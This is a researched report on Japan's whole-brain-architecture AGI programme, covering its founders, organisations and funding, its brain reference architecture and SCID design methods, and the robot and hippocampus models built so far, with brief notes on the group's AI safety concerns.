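# Whole-brain-architecture AGI research in Japan and its safety thinking

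## The people, organisations and ideas behind the research

The whole-brain-architecture (WBA) approach is a Japanese research programme that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of machine-learning modules, one per brain region, connected the way those regions are connected in the brain. It began with an open seminar in December 2013, and since 2015 it has had its own nonprofit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI). Several of its leading researchers have also written for years about the dangers of AGI, and two of them now help run the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a nonprofit that works on reducing those dangers.

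Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can solve a wide range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. Hiroshi Yamakawa, the AI researcher who chairs WBAI, defined it similarly in an interview with the Future of Life Institute (*Full Transcript*, 2017), contrasting it with existing AI, which handles the particular problem someone built it for. Superintelligence means an AI, or a society of AIs, far more capable than humans in almost every field. Yamakawa thought AGI might go from the level of one person to that of all humanity combined in "a few days or a few months", because many copies of a human-level AGI could work around the clock as AI researchers.

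Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend, but there is disagreement over whether those people are its developers or humanity as a whole. Koichi Takahashi, a computational biologist at the research institute RIKEN and at Keio University who chairs ALIGN, compared two definitions in a 2024 talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*. Under the first, from an international report published by the British government, an AI should follow its developer's values and intentions. Under the second, from the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, it should act in "our collective interests". Takahashi considered the usual research agenda too narrow under either definition because it tries to make today's models behave. He argued that AI keeps changing and does not function in isolation, so alignment research should also cover whole societies of humans, AIs and eventually AGIs.

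### How much of the brain to copy

Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, takes rather little from the brain. Its networks consist of simple units that add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, but engineers arrange them in whatever way works. Training adjusts the weights using backpropagation, an algorithm that sends errors backwards through the network, and researchers do not believe the brain does anything similar. Yuuji Ichisugi, who works at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and helped start the WBA effort, makes this point in *第37回 全脳アーキテクチャ勉強会* (2022), his slides for the 37th WBA seminar.

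Whole brain emulation is the other extreme. Carboncopies, which promotes it, describes it as reverse-engineering a biological brain to reproduce its processes on a different substrate, such as a computer. By Ichisugi's figures, the human cerebral cortex has about 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and much of what happens at that scale is still not understood. He concludes that nobody will soon rebuild the brain's functions from microscopic findings alone.

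The WBA approach sits between the two. The same cortex has only about 50 distinct areas, and neuroscientists already know a fair amount about what each one does and which others it connects to. So the plan is to copy the brain at that level, using its large-scale wiring as the layout and filling the regions with whatever machine-learning modules work. In slides from January 2014, which AIST hosts, Ichisugi compared this to taking a hint from birds to build a good aeroplane. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the brain was a "coarse reference" and that he had no ambition to understand all its intricacies. People still confused WBA with whole brain simulation. At BICA 2015, a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, WBAI's session included a panel discussion titled "Is WBA whole brain simulation?"

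### From a seminar to a nonprofit

Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, started the activity. They and Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu's research laboratories, spoke at the first open seminar on 19 December 2013, which about 100 people attended. The second, a month later, covered the cortex and deep learning and drew about 250. Takahashi planned the fourth, held in the Kansai region around Osaka. By February 2015 the organisers had held nine seminars, on subjects from the hippocampus to emotion. Ichisugi's attendance figures for those fourteen months add up to roughly 1,600, counting repeat attendees each time. By 2017 the Facebook group had more than 4,300 members.

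The argument that drew them is clearest in a short conference paper, *全脳アーキテクチャの解明を足がかりとした汎用人工知能の実現可能性*, in which Ichisugi (2014) considers whether working out the brain's overall design could lead to AGI. He wrote that neuroscientists already had computational models, though incomplete ones, of the main organs involved in intelligence, and that each model was a different kind of learning machine. The basal ganglia do reinforcement learning (learning from reward), the hippocampus works as a general-purpose associative memory, and the cortex finds patterns in unlabelled data. Nobody had worked out how these parts cooperate, and he proposed doing that next.

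Ichisugi rejected the objection that the brain may run on a principle science has not yet found, which would make combining known algorithms futile. He called this a modern form of vitalism and pointed out that every successful model in computational neuroscience had turned out to be ordinary information processing that a computer can reproduce. He attributed the brain's superior performance to prior knowledge about the world, which evolution had built in and anatomy could help to reveal. His argument is not conclusive, because the success of models of single organs does not rule out surprises when they are combined. His draft roadmap from January 2014 also shows how hard the forecasting was, since it put advanced language processing last, after robots that do simple labour.

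Funding came from Dwango, the internet company behind the video site Nico Nico Douga, which had been staging matches between professional players of shogi (Japanese chess) and computer programs. Its chairman, Mr Kawakami, saw the professionals finding it increasingly hard to win and began to think about opening an AI laboratory. He attended a WBA seminar in 2014, Yamakawa received an offer, and the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory opened that October. Yamakawa described it as a long-term investment not aimed at immediate profit. He said the work was done in small teams but gave no figure for the laboratory's size.

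WBAI followed in August 2015, according to *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016). Its founders had spent 2014 and 2015 settling on a definition of the approach, which was to create a human-like AGI "by learning from the architecture of the entire brain". The nonprofit's vision is "to create a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity", and its mission is "to promote the open development of whole brain architecture". Yamakawa worried that a private owner of a working brain-like AGI might not use it for the general good, so he wanted many people to build it jointly, as a public good that nobody could own. WBAI promoted the research through seminars, hackathons and shared software, while the Dwango laboratory both supported WBAI and did development work itself. Having a company's laboratory as a main developer of a public good creates some tension, though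 Yamakawa said that the laboratory's research was open too.

In 2017, WBAI's official goal was AGI by around 2030, the average of estimates from the people involved. Yamakawa had guessed 2023 in a survey around 2011–12.

Yamakawa also helped found a special interest group on AGI within the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the national association for the field. The group's reports begin with AGI-001 in 2015. In that first batch, Itaya, Takahashi and colleagues (2015) presented *Brain-inspired Computing Architecture (BriCA)*, software for connecting machine-learning components into a brain-like whole. By 2022 the group had held its twentieth meeting.

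### Who does what

Yamakawa has been involved in this research throughout. He took a master's degree in physics, switched to neural networks in 1989 and wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning. According to his profile on the discussion forum LessWrong, he joined Fujitsu in 1992, directed the Dwango laboratory until March 2019, and has also been chief editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. After Dwango he was based in academia. In 2021 the University of Tokyo announced, in *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化*, that he had standardised the brain reference architecture, a data format that turns knowledge of the brain into a software specification. The university listed him as belonging to two of its faculties and to RIKEN, and as head of WBAI.

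Takahashi came from biology and worked on an AI-driven robot that found the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells by itself. In 2017 he was co-representative of WBAI and served as an expert on the communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI development. Matsuo was then a vice-chair of WBAI and headed the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Naoya Arakawa, a researcher at WBAI, worked on the BriCA software and wrote the 2016 paper with Yamakawa that presented the organisation to an international audience.

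### ALIGN and its symbiosis chapter

For most of this time the Japanese researchers had limited contact with the alignment field abroad. In March 2023 Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Tokyo company working on AI and neuroscience, tried to change that with a two-day workshop in Tokyo, the Japan Alignment Conference. Conjecture and Araya (2023) wrote in their *Event details* that safety research in Japan and the West had "progressed mostly independently of one another". They expected 30 to 40 participants, including people from WBAI, RIKEN, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest American groups in the field.

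ALIGN grew out of that meeting, according to AI Safety Tokyo, a local study and events group. Its founding date is unclear. Takahashi's slides list it as "established Sep. 2024", but he presented them on 30 June 2024, when ALIGN already had webinars, study groups and about 100 active members on Slack. Either the year should be 2023 or the date refers to a legal registration that was still to come. Takahashi was chair, Araya's chief executive Ryota Kanai was co-founder, and Yamakawa was one of the directors. A members' slide by Hayashi (2025), another director, still shows Takahashi leading the group a year later. Takahashi's stated objective was to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within a year and a half. He saw little attention there to long-term risks.

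On 1 January 2026 ALIGN added an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, chaired by Yamakawa. It starts from a manifesto he published in June 2025, which calls for humans and AIs to live together and protect each other's well-being. The chapter's council has more than a dozen members, including some from outside computer science. ALIGN's *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026) lists a legal philosopher, a phenomenologist, a sociologist of risk and a computational neuroscientist who works on reinforcement learning.

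### Money and activity in 2026

These organisations are small. In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a survey of the field, Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, reports that ALIGN has six board members, monthly panel talks and a budget of about zero. The government's AI Safety Institute has about 30 employees and $56 million. Koskinen estimates that without new funding, all the other Japanese groups together would employ the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people in 2027. These estimates come from someone who is openly asking for money, but Takahashi's slides had already shown that ALIGN relies on volunteers. The symbiosis chapter accepts donations through ALIGN.

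WBAI's finances also look thin. It ran a monthly crowdfunding campaign from October 2022 to October 2025, through which Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2023) sent backers items such as *BRAロードマップ*, a draft technical roadmap for completing the whole architecture. The campaign page lists 29 progress reports and 0 supporters. The zero may only mean that monthly pledges lapsed when the campaign closed, but there is no sign that the campaign raised much. It is unclear how much of the work's funding comes from KAKENHI, the education ministry's grants for academic research.

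WBAI was still active in the spring of 2026. That April, Yamakawa (2026) extended the deadline for the *WBAI Incentive Award 2026* to 31 May because the application form had broken. The award is a certificate and 50,000 yen (roughly $300) for contributions to brain-inspired AGI. The 2025 winners worked at a French university and at Carnegie Mellon, so the organisation has some reach abroad. Yamakawa planned to present the 2026 award at the 11th WBA symposium in the summer or autumn; Yamakawa (2025), in *Calling for Applications*, had announced the 10th for the same season a year earlier. It is unconfirmed whether the 11th symposium took place or whether WBAI was active in the last months of 2026. In June 2026 Yamakawa also spoke in *AI and Society* (2026), a session at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, where the programme lists him under the University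 of Tokyo and ALIGN.

### One group, two jobs

ALIGN's founding may have been partly a reaction to ChatGPT, but the worry about AGI's dangers is much older. In a 2014 paper written to promote brain-like AGI, Ichisugi warned that an artificial brain would have no natural lifespan and could easily modify and copy itself. He wanted robots on the market to have no more strength, learning ability or reasoning than they needed, and the law to treat highly intelligent ones as potential weapons. In July 2015, a month before WBAI's founding, Yamakawa sketched a future society of augmented humans and public AIs under the purview of a superintelligence. These researchers took the dangers seriously because they expected to succeed. They were aiming for AGI by 2030 and thought superintelligence could follow within months. Workshops with Western researchers then brought them into the wider AI safety field,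 and ALIGN gave them a place to work on safety. Yamakawa's attention has since shifted a long way from how to build a brain. The seven posts he published on LessWrong between January 2024 and August 2025 were all about ethics, survival or coexistence in a world with advanced AI.

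## How a brain's wiring becomes a software specification

The fullest account of how to build a brain-like AGI is *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021), which predates Yamakawa's turn towards ethics. It starts from a search problem. Many AI researchers hoped to reach AGI by combining deep learning with other computational mechanisms, but they had no theory of which mechanisms to combine or how to connect them. Even twenty modules, each of which may or may not send signals to each of the others, can be wired in 2^380 ways (a number with 115 digits), before anyone has decided what the modules compute. A computer could in principle search the possible designs automatically, but Yamakawa thought the computing power was out of reach for the time being. The brain is a working example of general intelligence, so engineers who consider only designs that resemble it have far fewer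 to try.

The WBA approach assumes that several machine-learning modules, each with a well-defined function, can together do what the brain does. Yamakawa treats this as a hypothesis, and the best support for it is still Ichisugi's 2014 argument, which is based on successful models of single brain organs. Yamakawa also accepted that machine intelligence need not stay within biological limits. He offered a brain-like architecture as a milestone that AGI researchers could agree on and as a way to reach AGI faster.

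According to the University of Tokyo, WBAI took several years to identify the obstacles it faced. Very few people understand both neuroscience and software development, and training more of them is hard. The neuroscience of the whole brain is too much for one person to grasp. It was also unclear how much anatomical detail a programmer should copy. Yamakawa addressed the first two problems by dividing the labour. People who know neuroscience write a specification in a standard format, the brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers build software from it without having to master neuroscience. He calls this BRA-driven development.

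### How much detail to copy

Yamakawa chose to copy the brain at a level of detail that neuroscientists call mesoscopic, between large organs such as the neocortex, hippocampus and cerebellum and the chemistry inside each neuron. A programmer who knows only that the hippocampus connects to the neocortex has almost no idea what to write. Copying the chemistry would make the design far more complicated, and the finished program would need much more computing power. The mesoscopic level is finer than the 50 or so cortical areas in Ichisugi's early plan, since a single area can contain several kinds of neuron that send signals to different places.

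The smallest unit at this level is the "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of the same type within the same brain region. Yamakawa chose it by analogy with software. When one software component passes a value, called an argument, to another, the value must have the same meaning in both. Something similar seems to happen between neurons, because chemical contact at the tip of an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) lets the receiving cell identify the sender's type. So a group of same-type neurons can plausibly represent one argument, such as "current speed" or "expected reward".

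In some well-studied regions, the variables in neuroscientists' models match uniform circuits. This evidence is encouraging but covers only a few regions, and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) still presents the link between cell type and meaning as a hypothesis. If neurons of one type in one region carried several unrelated signals, the specification's basic unit would be too coarse.

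### The anatomical half and the functional half

The anatomical half of the BRA is the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph. Its nodes are circuits, which may overlap and can be as small as one uniform circuit or as large as the entire visual cortex. Its links are connections, bundles of axons that carry signals in one direction. A connection can end at a circuit of any size but must start from a uniform circuit, so every signal in the graph comes from a specific type of source.

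For each uniform circuit, contributors record the neurotransmitter, whether the neurons excite or inhibit their targets, roughly how many neurons there are, and which publications support the entry. The counts are tedious to collect, but they help the designer because the number of axons in a connection limits how much information can pass through it. That limit is a hint about what the components at either end might be computing.

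The BIF describes a composite of several mammals' brains, not the brain of any one species. Yamakawa wrote that it seemed to contain "chimeric data". WBAI's current rules call for human and ape data for the neocortex and mainly rodent data for everything below it, because of what data is available. In 2021 there was no comprehensive count of neurons by region for humans. For mice, a researcher could estimate the number of axons running from one area to another by taking the number of neurons in the first area from one atlas and multiplying it by the share that project to the second, taken from another atlas. Yamakawa justifies combining species on the grounds that anatomy at this scale seems to play a similar role across them. Still, any differences between human and rodent wiring in the hippocampus or basal ganglia will tend to drop out of the specification, and those differences might matter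 for a project aiming at human-like intelligence.

The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). It borrows the component diagram from software engineering, in which boxes stand for parts of a program and lines show the dependencies between them. In an HCD, each box also corresponds to a circuit in the BIF, and each line to an anatomical connection. The diagram is hypothetical because nobody can guarantee that the brain works that way. Several HCDs can describe the same circuit, and Yamakawa wants the database to accept them even when they contradict each other, provided each passes inspection. Neuroscience often has rival theories that nobody can yet rule out, and picking one too early could mean discarding the right design.

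### A worked example: the basal ganglia

Yamakawa illustrates the format with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. The top-level function in this example is actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses what to do, a "critic" estimates how promising the current situation is, and both learn from the same error signal.

The BIF shows four uniform circuits, and the HCD has a component for each. One circuit, in a part of the striatum called the matrix, maps to a component that calculates action values. An action value is the total reward an animal can expect from taking a particular action now, with later rewards counting for less. Another circuit, which releases dopamine from the substantia nigra, maps to a component that calculates the temporal-difference error. The dopamine pathway maps to the line that carries this error to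 other components.

The temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse things went than expected. The standard formula is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's estimate for the situation before the action, V(s′) is its estimate for the situation afterwards, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Learning then moves the old estimate a small step in the direction of the error:

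V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

where α is the learning rate. In a simple version, the same correction applies to the value of the chosen action.

Suppose a rat stands at a fork. Its critic assigns the fork a value of 4, and its action value for turning left is 3. The rat turns left, gets a reward of 1 and arrives at a place with a value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. With α = 0.1, the value of the fork rises from 4 to 4.15 and the value of turning left rises from 3 to 3.15. If the place had a value of 2 instead, the error would have been −1.2, and the value of turning left would have dropped to 2.88.

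A programmer can write this without knowing what a substantia nigra is, because the HCD lists the components, what each one sends and which other components receive it. But the basal ganglia are about the easiest case Yamakawa could have picked. He adapted the diagram from earlier work, including a 2008 paper on how cocaine affects the striatum, so neuroscientists had proposed the function long before anyone drew the HCD. The example illustrates the format well but doesn't test whether the method can find an unknown function.

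### Finding the function: the SCID method

Most of the brain has no such ready-made model. Neuroscientists usually identify what a circuit does by finding neurons whose activity tracks something in the outside world, such as hippocampal cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. They rarely find such clear correlations deep inside the brain, where signals from many sources mix. Yamakawa's alternative, the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method, relies mainly on anatomy. Since anatomists have mapped connections across nearly the whole rodent brain, he expects the method to work almost anywhere in the brain.

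SCID has three steps.

1. The designer collects the anatomy of a region of interest as a BIF and decides what the region does as a whole, its top-level function. The designer also checks that some software design could turn the region's inputs into its outputs, because otherwise there would be nothing to decompose.
2. The designer breaks the top-level function down into smaller functions and assigns them to circuits, in as many different ways as possible. Each way is a candidate HCD.
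3. The designer rejects candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

Yamakawa counts a study of path integration as the first use of the method. Path integration is how an animal keeps track of its position from its own movements, as when walking in the dark. *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex of Hippocampal Formation* (Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function that takes a starting position, a head direction and a speed, and returns a new position. Researchers already knew that it happens in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and that it involves grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. But grid cells occur throughout the layers of that cortex, so it was unclear which ones do the calculation.

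The team reviewed 77 papers and drew one diagram of the connections between the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus and their neighbours, marking which kinds of cell occur where. They then wrote path integration as an algorithm and listed its requirements. Small errors build up as an animal moves, so the algorithm has to send its position estimate to the hippocampus, where visual information can correct it, and get the corrected position back as the starting point for the next round. Rats also seem to predict where they are about to be, so the algorithm needs a predicted speed as well as the current one.

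They first looked for the source of the predicted speed. In their algorithm it comes from comparing two positions a moment apart, so the responsible area needs speed cells, grid cells and two separate inputs from the hippocampal region. Of five candidates, only layers III and Vb of the medial entorhinal cortex had all of these. The team then turned to path integration itself. Seven candidates have grid cells, and two further conditions eliminated five of them:

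| Candidate | Route to the part of the hippocampus that corrects errors | Input from the source of predicted speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer II, stellate cells | Direct | From layer III or Vb | Kept |
| Layer II, pyramidal cells | None | Not checked | Rejected |
| Layer III | Through layer II stellate cells | From layer Vb | Kept |
| Layer Va | None | Not checked | Rejected |
| Layer Vb | Through layer II stellate cells | None that fits | Rejected |
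| Presubiculum | Through layers III and II | None | Rejected |
| Parasubiculum | Through layer II stellate cells | None | Rejected |

Both remaining candidates also receive the corrected position and the head direction, so those conditions could not separate them. The last condition, an input for current speed, did not help either, because nobody knew where the brain generates that signal. Other experiments had shown that switching off stellate cells impairs spatial learning, which makes them the stronger candidate, but the team called this conjecture and kept both candidates. They also suggested experiments that could help to decide. For example, the case for the stellate cells would be stronger if the parasubiculum were found to carry information about the animal's past position.

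Narrowing seven candidates to two gives experimenters something specific to check, but it is unclear how much of the narrowing comes from anatomy. The conditions follow from the team's own algorithm, and the team ruled out layer Vb partly by assuming that one area would not both predict speed and integrate the path. The two results also depend on each other, since layer III can only be the answer if layer Vb supplies the predicted speed. The study also tried to place only one algorithm, whereas SCID, as Yamakawa later described it, should compare many ways of breaking up the function. An algorithm with different needs might have led to a different layer.

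### From the diagram to a working program

Once an HCD exists, Yamakawa recommends "stub-driven" development. The programmer first builds every component as a stub, a simple stand-in that follows fixed rules and learns nothing, and gets the whole system running. Learning modules then replace the stubs one at a time. For the basal ganglia, the programmer might start with a fixed table of action values, check that the error signal reaches the right components, and only then let the table learn. Yamakawa advises against connecting all the learning modules at once because they often behave somewhat differently from what their designer intended, and the trouble grows quickly when several of them depend on each other. Programmers can use ordinary deep-learning tools or WBAI's BriCA software, or they can turn the HCD into a probabilistic model, as in *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model*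 (2021).

A program built this way handles only the task assumed in its HCD. General intelligence also requires knowledge gained in one task to be available in others. Yamakawa's solution is merge development. For example, one team might write a program that passes data through components A, C and E, while another team's program for a different task uses B, D and F. Components C and D may do much the same job, but this would be hard to notice by comparing the programs. If both teams worked from the BRA, the specification would list C and D under the same brain circuit, which marks them as candidates for merging. The engineers could then keep whichever is more faithful to the brain, or write a new component that combines the strengths of both.

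The approach's generality depends entirely on this step, which was still a plan in 2021 and could prove difficult. Yamakawa acknowledges that two components for the same circuit may perform different functions, depending on the HCD behind each. Engineers can use the shared circuit to decide where to look for overlap, but they still have to find one computation that can do both jobs. Such a computation presumably exists if the brain does both with a single circuit, but the anatomy doesn't show what it is.

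### Measuring how brain-like the result is

Software tends to drift away from biology as engineers improve it, so Yamakawa wants them to keep checking its biological plausibility. He splits this check into adequacy, which is how well the BRA agrees with neuroscience, and fidelity, which is how well the software agrees with the BRA. Programmers can then test fidelity even if they can't judge the neuroscience.

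Reviewers assess each dataset's adequacy before WBAI publishes it. An anatomical entry must be new to the database and supported by the scientific literature, normally by at least one peer-reviewed article. Reviewers check whether the HCD's structure matches the anatomy, whether its behaviour fits physiological observations, and whether its components could together achieve the region's purpose. Since February 2023, contributors have been able to submit their data through BRAES (2023), a WBAI website that also publishes accepted submissions.

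*BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) describes a spreadsheet that automates part of the checking by marking an error wherever an HCD uses a projection with no anatomical support. Designers still have some room to guess. If they need a uniform circuit that nobody has documented, they can add one and label it "makeshift". If anatomists have only shown that two large areas connect, a designer may cite that as indirect evidence for a connection between smaller circuits inside them. These allowances are probably unavoidable given the gaps in the data, but they loosen the constraint where the least is known.

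Yamakawa lists four ways to assess fidelity:

- structural similarity, or whether the program's layout matches the BIF
- functional similarity, or whether each component behaves as the HCD specifies during a task
- activity reproducibility, or whether a component's activity resembles recordings from the corresponding neurons
- performance, or how well the whole system works

Performance is an odd item, since a program can work well without resembling a brain. He also suggests disabling part of the software to see whether the resulting faults resemble those of a person with a brain injury or mental illness. That would be a more demanding test, because programmers are less likely to have built in the right failures on purpose. The results also matter for safety, since the group's safety case for brain-like AGI assumes that the software really does resemble a brain.

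A design can pass the adequacy review without being right about the brain. In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) designed a model of the hippocampus and its surroundings and argued that it met all three of Yamakawa's criteria: sound anatomy, an HCD that matches it, and a mechanism that could work. For the third, they ran no new program or simulation, but pointed out that their design extends robot mapping and localisation software that already works. This is a fair argument that the design is feasible, but much weaker evidence that a rat's hippocampus does the same thing.

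### Whether wiring pins down function

The method is only useful if anatomy rules out most wrong diagrams. In its guide, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative warns that anatomy often fails to do this for a small region with simple wiring, because many hypotheses about the region's function fit that wiring. It advises designers to choose a reasonably wide region.

Yamakawa, Fukawa and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination*, report that SCID works only for narrow brain regions. Describing a large part of the brain down to every uniform circuit is a huge task, and so is breaking an abstract ability like imagination into functions that small. The designer therefore needs a region wide enough for its anatomy to rule out some possibilities but narrow enough for a person to describe. The entorhinal cortex may be about the right size, but it is unclear how many other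 regions are.

Their solution is a "function-oriented" version of SCID that works in the other direction. The designer defines an ability, breaks it into functions, designs components to perform them, and only then looks for brain regions whose inputs and outputs fit. If no region fits, the designer goes back and divides the functions differently. The team applied this method to imagination and produced five components. One of them marks off parts of the neocortex for imagining by blocking incoming sensory signals, and the team assigned it to the claustrum, a small structure with connections to much of the neocortex. The paper also cites other researchers who link the claustrum to attention, to picking out important stimuli or to consciousness. Biological constraints still influence how the designer divides the functions, but most of the anatomical checking now comes at the end. Because many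 brain regions are poorly understood, a designer can probably find regions that seem to fit a plausible set of components.

In one test, two designs based on the same anatomy behaved very differently. Nakashima, Otake and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization*, used SCID to build two navigation programs for a simulated robot. One represented three parts of the hippocampus with a single variable, while the other gave one of those parts, CA1, its own variable. The researchers then moved the robot without warning to see whether it could work out its new position, running 20 trials in each of four scenarios. The program with the separate CA1 variable recovered every time in three scenarios and 45% of the time in the fourth. The other program never recovered in three scenarios and recovered 45% of the time in the remaining one.

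The difference in performance may come from the finer anatomical detail or from how the programs handled the robot's position, which one treated as an input and the other as an observation to combine with the camera image. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Neither program strictly matched the BIF, because the researchers added some pathways and merged some regions by hypothesis. The results do show that the anatomy was compatible with both a design that worked and one that mostly failed, and that a performance test was needed to tell them apart.

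Neuroscientists have studied the general question with much better wiring data. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) start from the connectome, a map of the synapses between individual neurons, and note that it does not constrain each neuron's physiological properties. An abstract of the same theory on the seminar site World Wide (2024) reports that the connectome often does not determine a network's dynamics, even when the network performs a specific task. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. A BIF has far less information than a connectome, since it only describes bundles of axons between groups of cells. However, SCID only tries to recover a rough division of labour, for which less data might be enough.

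Other results are more encouraging for Yamakawa. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used wiring data to generate detailed hypotheses about how the fly's circuits work. They found that this is more likely to succeed when neurons connect to relatively few others, as they do in real brains. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found that biologically constrained neural networks made better predictions than standard ones in new conditions. Structure clearly carries information about function, but the fly result relied on wiring data far more detailed than a BIF, and the theoretical work suggests adding recordings of neural activity. SCID allows designers to consult such recordings, and they may need to do so more often than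 the method's emphasis on anatomy implies.

Yamakawa and colleagues also argue that many architectures might produce imagination alone, but few could support the full range of human abilities, and the brain's is at least one of those few. On this view, it matters less if many diagrams remain possible for a single region, because most of them won't fit with the diagrams for neighbouring regions. In its guide, WBAI therefore tells designers to keep a full list of surviving candidates so that they don't run out of options later. This is a sensible way to use weak constraints, much like solving a crossword in which each clue has several possible answers. But it only helps once a large part of the brain has HCDs, and nobody has shown that workable general architectures are rare.

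### Whether evolved brains come apart like software

Engineers break a program into parts with separate jobs to make it easier to build and repair. Brains didn't evolve under that constraint, so a circuit can serve several purposes or keep features left over from an ancestor, and one function can spread across many regions. Yamakawa raises this problem and concedes that treating a natural brain like an artefact might not give the desired results. He answers that the brain's mechanisms often do serve a purpose because natural selection shaped them, and that computational neuroscientists already assume this whenever they derive an algorithm for a brain function.

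That answers only part of the objection. The heart's purpose is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that each piece of it has a job that an engineer could specify separately. Fukawa and colleagues point out that the medial entorhinal cortex does more than path integration, so an HCD that explains path integration perfectly would still leave out part of what the circuit does. Brain circuits are also full of loops, which the probabilistic models that some of these researchers use cannot contain. Taniguchi and colleagues got around this by treating a returning signal as an input to the next moment in time. This is reasonable, since signals in the brain take time to travel, but it also adapts the anatomy to suit the software.

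WBAI's guide tries to prevent designers from reading too much purpose into a circuit by distinguishing a "capability", which a circuit has because of its structure, from a "requirement", which comes from the designer's goal. For example, two groups of neurons that inhibit each other have the capability to switch between two patterns of activity, whatever larger system they belong to. Choosing between two actions is a requirement that this circuit could meet, though other circuits could meet it too. Designers have to explain why the capability is enough to meet the requirement, so a reviewer can see which part of the claim rests on anatomy and which part is the designer's interpretation.

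Yamakawa also allowed that something might still be missing even after all the brain's computational mechanisms seemed to work together in software. He expected the gap to become apparent at that stage, which comes late, after the BIF, the HCDs and an integrated program for nearly the whole brain. Until then, developers might struggle to tell a missing principle from an ordinary design mistake.

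## What the programme has built and how it stands against large language models

The WBA programme has so far produced mostly specifications. A few programs run, each covering a small set of abilities, but nobody has assembled a whole-brain system. The table lists the main products and what exists of each.

| Product | What exists |
|---|---|
| Whole-brain probabilistic generative model (2021) | A design, plus robot prototypes that predate it |
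| Hippocampal model (2021) | A design |
| Navigation software based on the hippocampus (2024) | A program tested on a simulated robot |
| Hippocampus–amygdala data (2025) | A specification with no program yet |
| BRAES and BDBRA | A running website and a growing database |
| BITS (2025) | A framework for building and testing programs |
| Fifth WBA hackathon (2020–21) | A finished competition with no scores on its page |

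### How separate modules learn together

The most ambitious item is the whole-brain probabilistic generative model, which Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues proposed in the perspective paper *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model*. They wanted a robot that keeps learning from its own senses, with all its modules learning at once. That is hard if each module uses a different kind of machine learning, so they proposed building every module as the same kind of model.

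A generative model describes how hidden causes produce the data that a system observes. Suppose a robot sees an object and hears someone name it. The picture is x, the sound is y, and the hidden cause z is the kind of object. The model is then

P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x|z) P(y|z)

which means that the kind of object has some probability, and that it in turn affects how the picture looks and how the word sounds. The robot can work backwards from x and y to the most likely z.

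The SERKET framework splits this model between modules. Akira Taniguchi (2025) explained the procedure in a WBA workshop talk, *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*. The image module calculates the probability of each z given the picture and sends those probabilities to the speech module, which combines them with the sound and sends back its own estimate. The image module then selects z and adjusts its parameters to match.

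For example, the picture alone might suggest a 60% probability of a cup and 40% of a ball, while the sound alone suggests 90% and 10%. If cups and balls are equally common, the robot multiplies the probabilities, getting 0.54 for the cup and 0.04 for the ball, which rescale to 93% and 7%. The image module then learns from this picture as a near-certain cup, although nobody labelled it. Likewise, a clear picture might help the speech module with a mumbled word.

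The modules only exchange probabilities, so separate teams can write them without knowing each other's code. This suits the project's aim of having different people build different brain regions. But the design doesn't guarantee that hundreds of modules would learn well together, and Taniguchi still listed scaling among the open problems in November 2025.

Some of this works on real robots. One robot learned object concepts and the words for them by interacting with people, another learned to use objects from its own experience, and a third learned the names of places. But the main prototype followed a rough division of labour proposed by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, in which the cortex finds patterns, the basal ganglia learn from reward and the cerebellum learns from corrected errors. It did not use the brain reference architecture (BRA), and Taniguchi described connecting the two as the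 next step. The robots are therefore good evidence that modules can learn together, but not that detailed anatomy helps.

### Work on single regions

The hippocampal model uses detailed anatomy, but Taniguchi and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis. One of its new ideas concerns phase precession, the way a place cell's firing shifts within each cycle of a brain rhythm as the animal moves. They treated this as a queue of events, and the model repeats its inference along the queue. The programme's best test result came from the 2024 navigation software. The better of its versions usually recovered the simulated robot's position after losing track of it.

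Taniguchi's group then combined the hippocampus data with data for the amygdala, which is involved in fear. They want a mobile robot whose route-finding adapts to emotion, for instance by avoiding places where something bad happened. As of the November 2025 talk, this small trial of connecting brain regions had produced a combined anatomical specification, but the group had not yet built the computational model.

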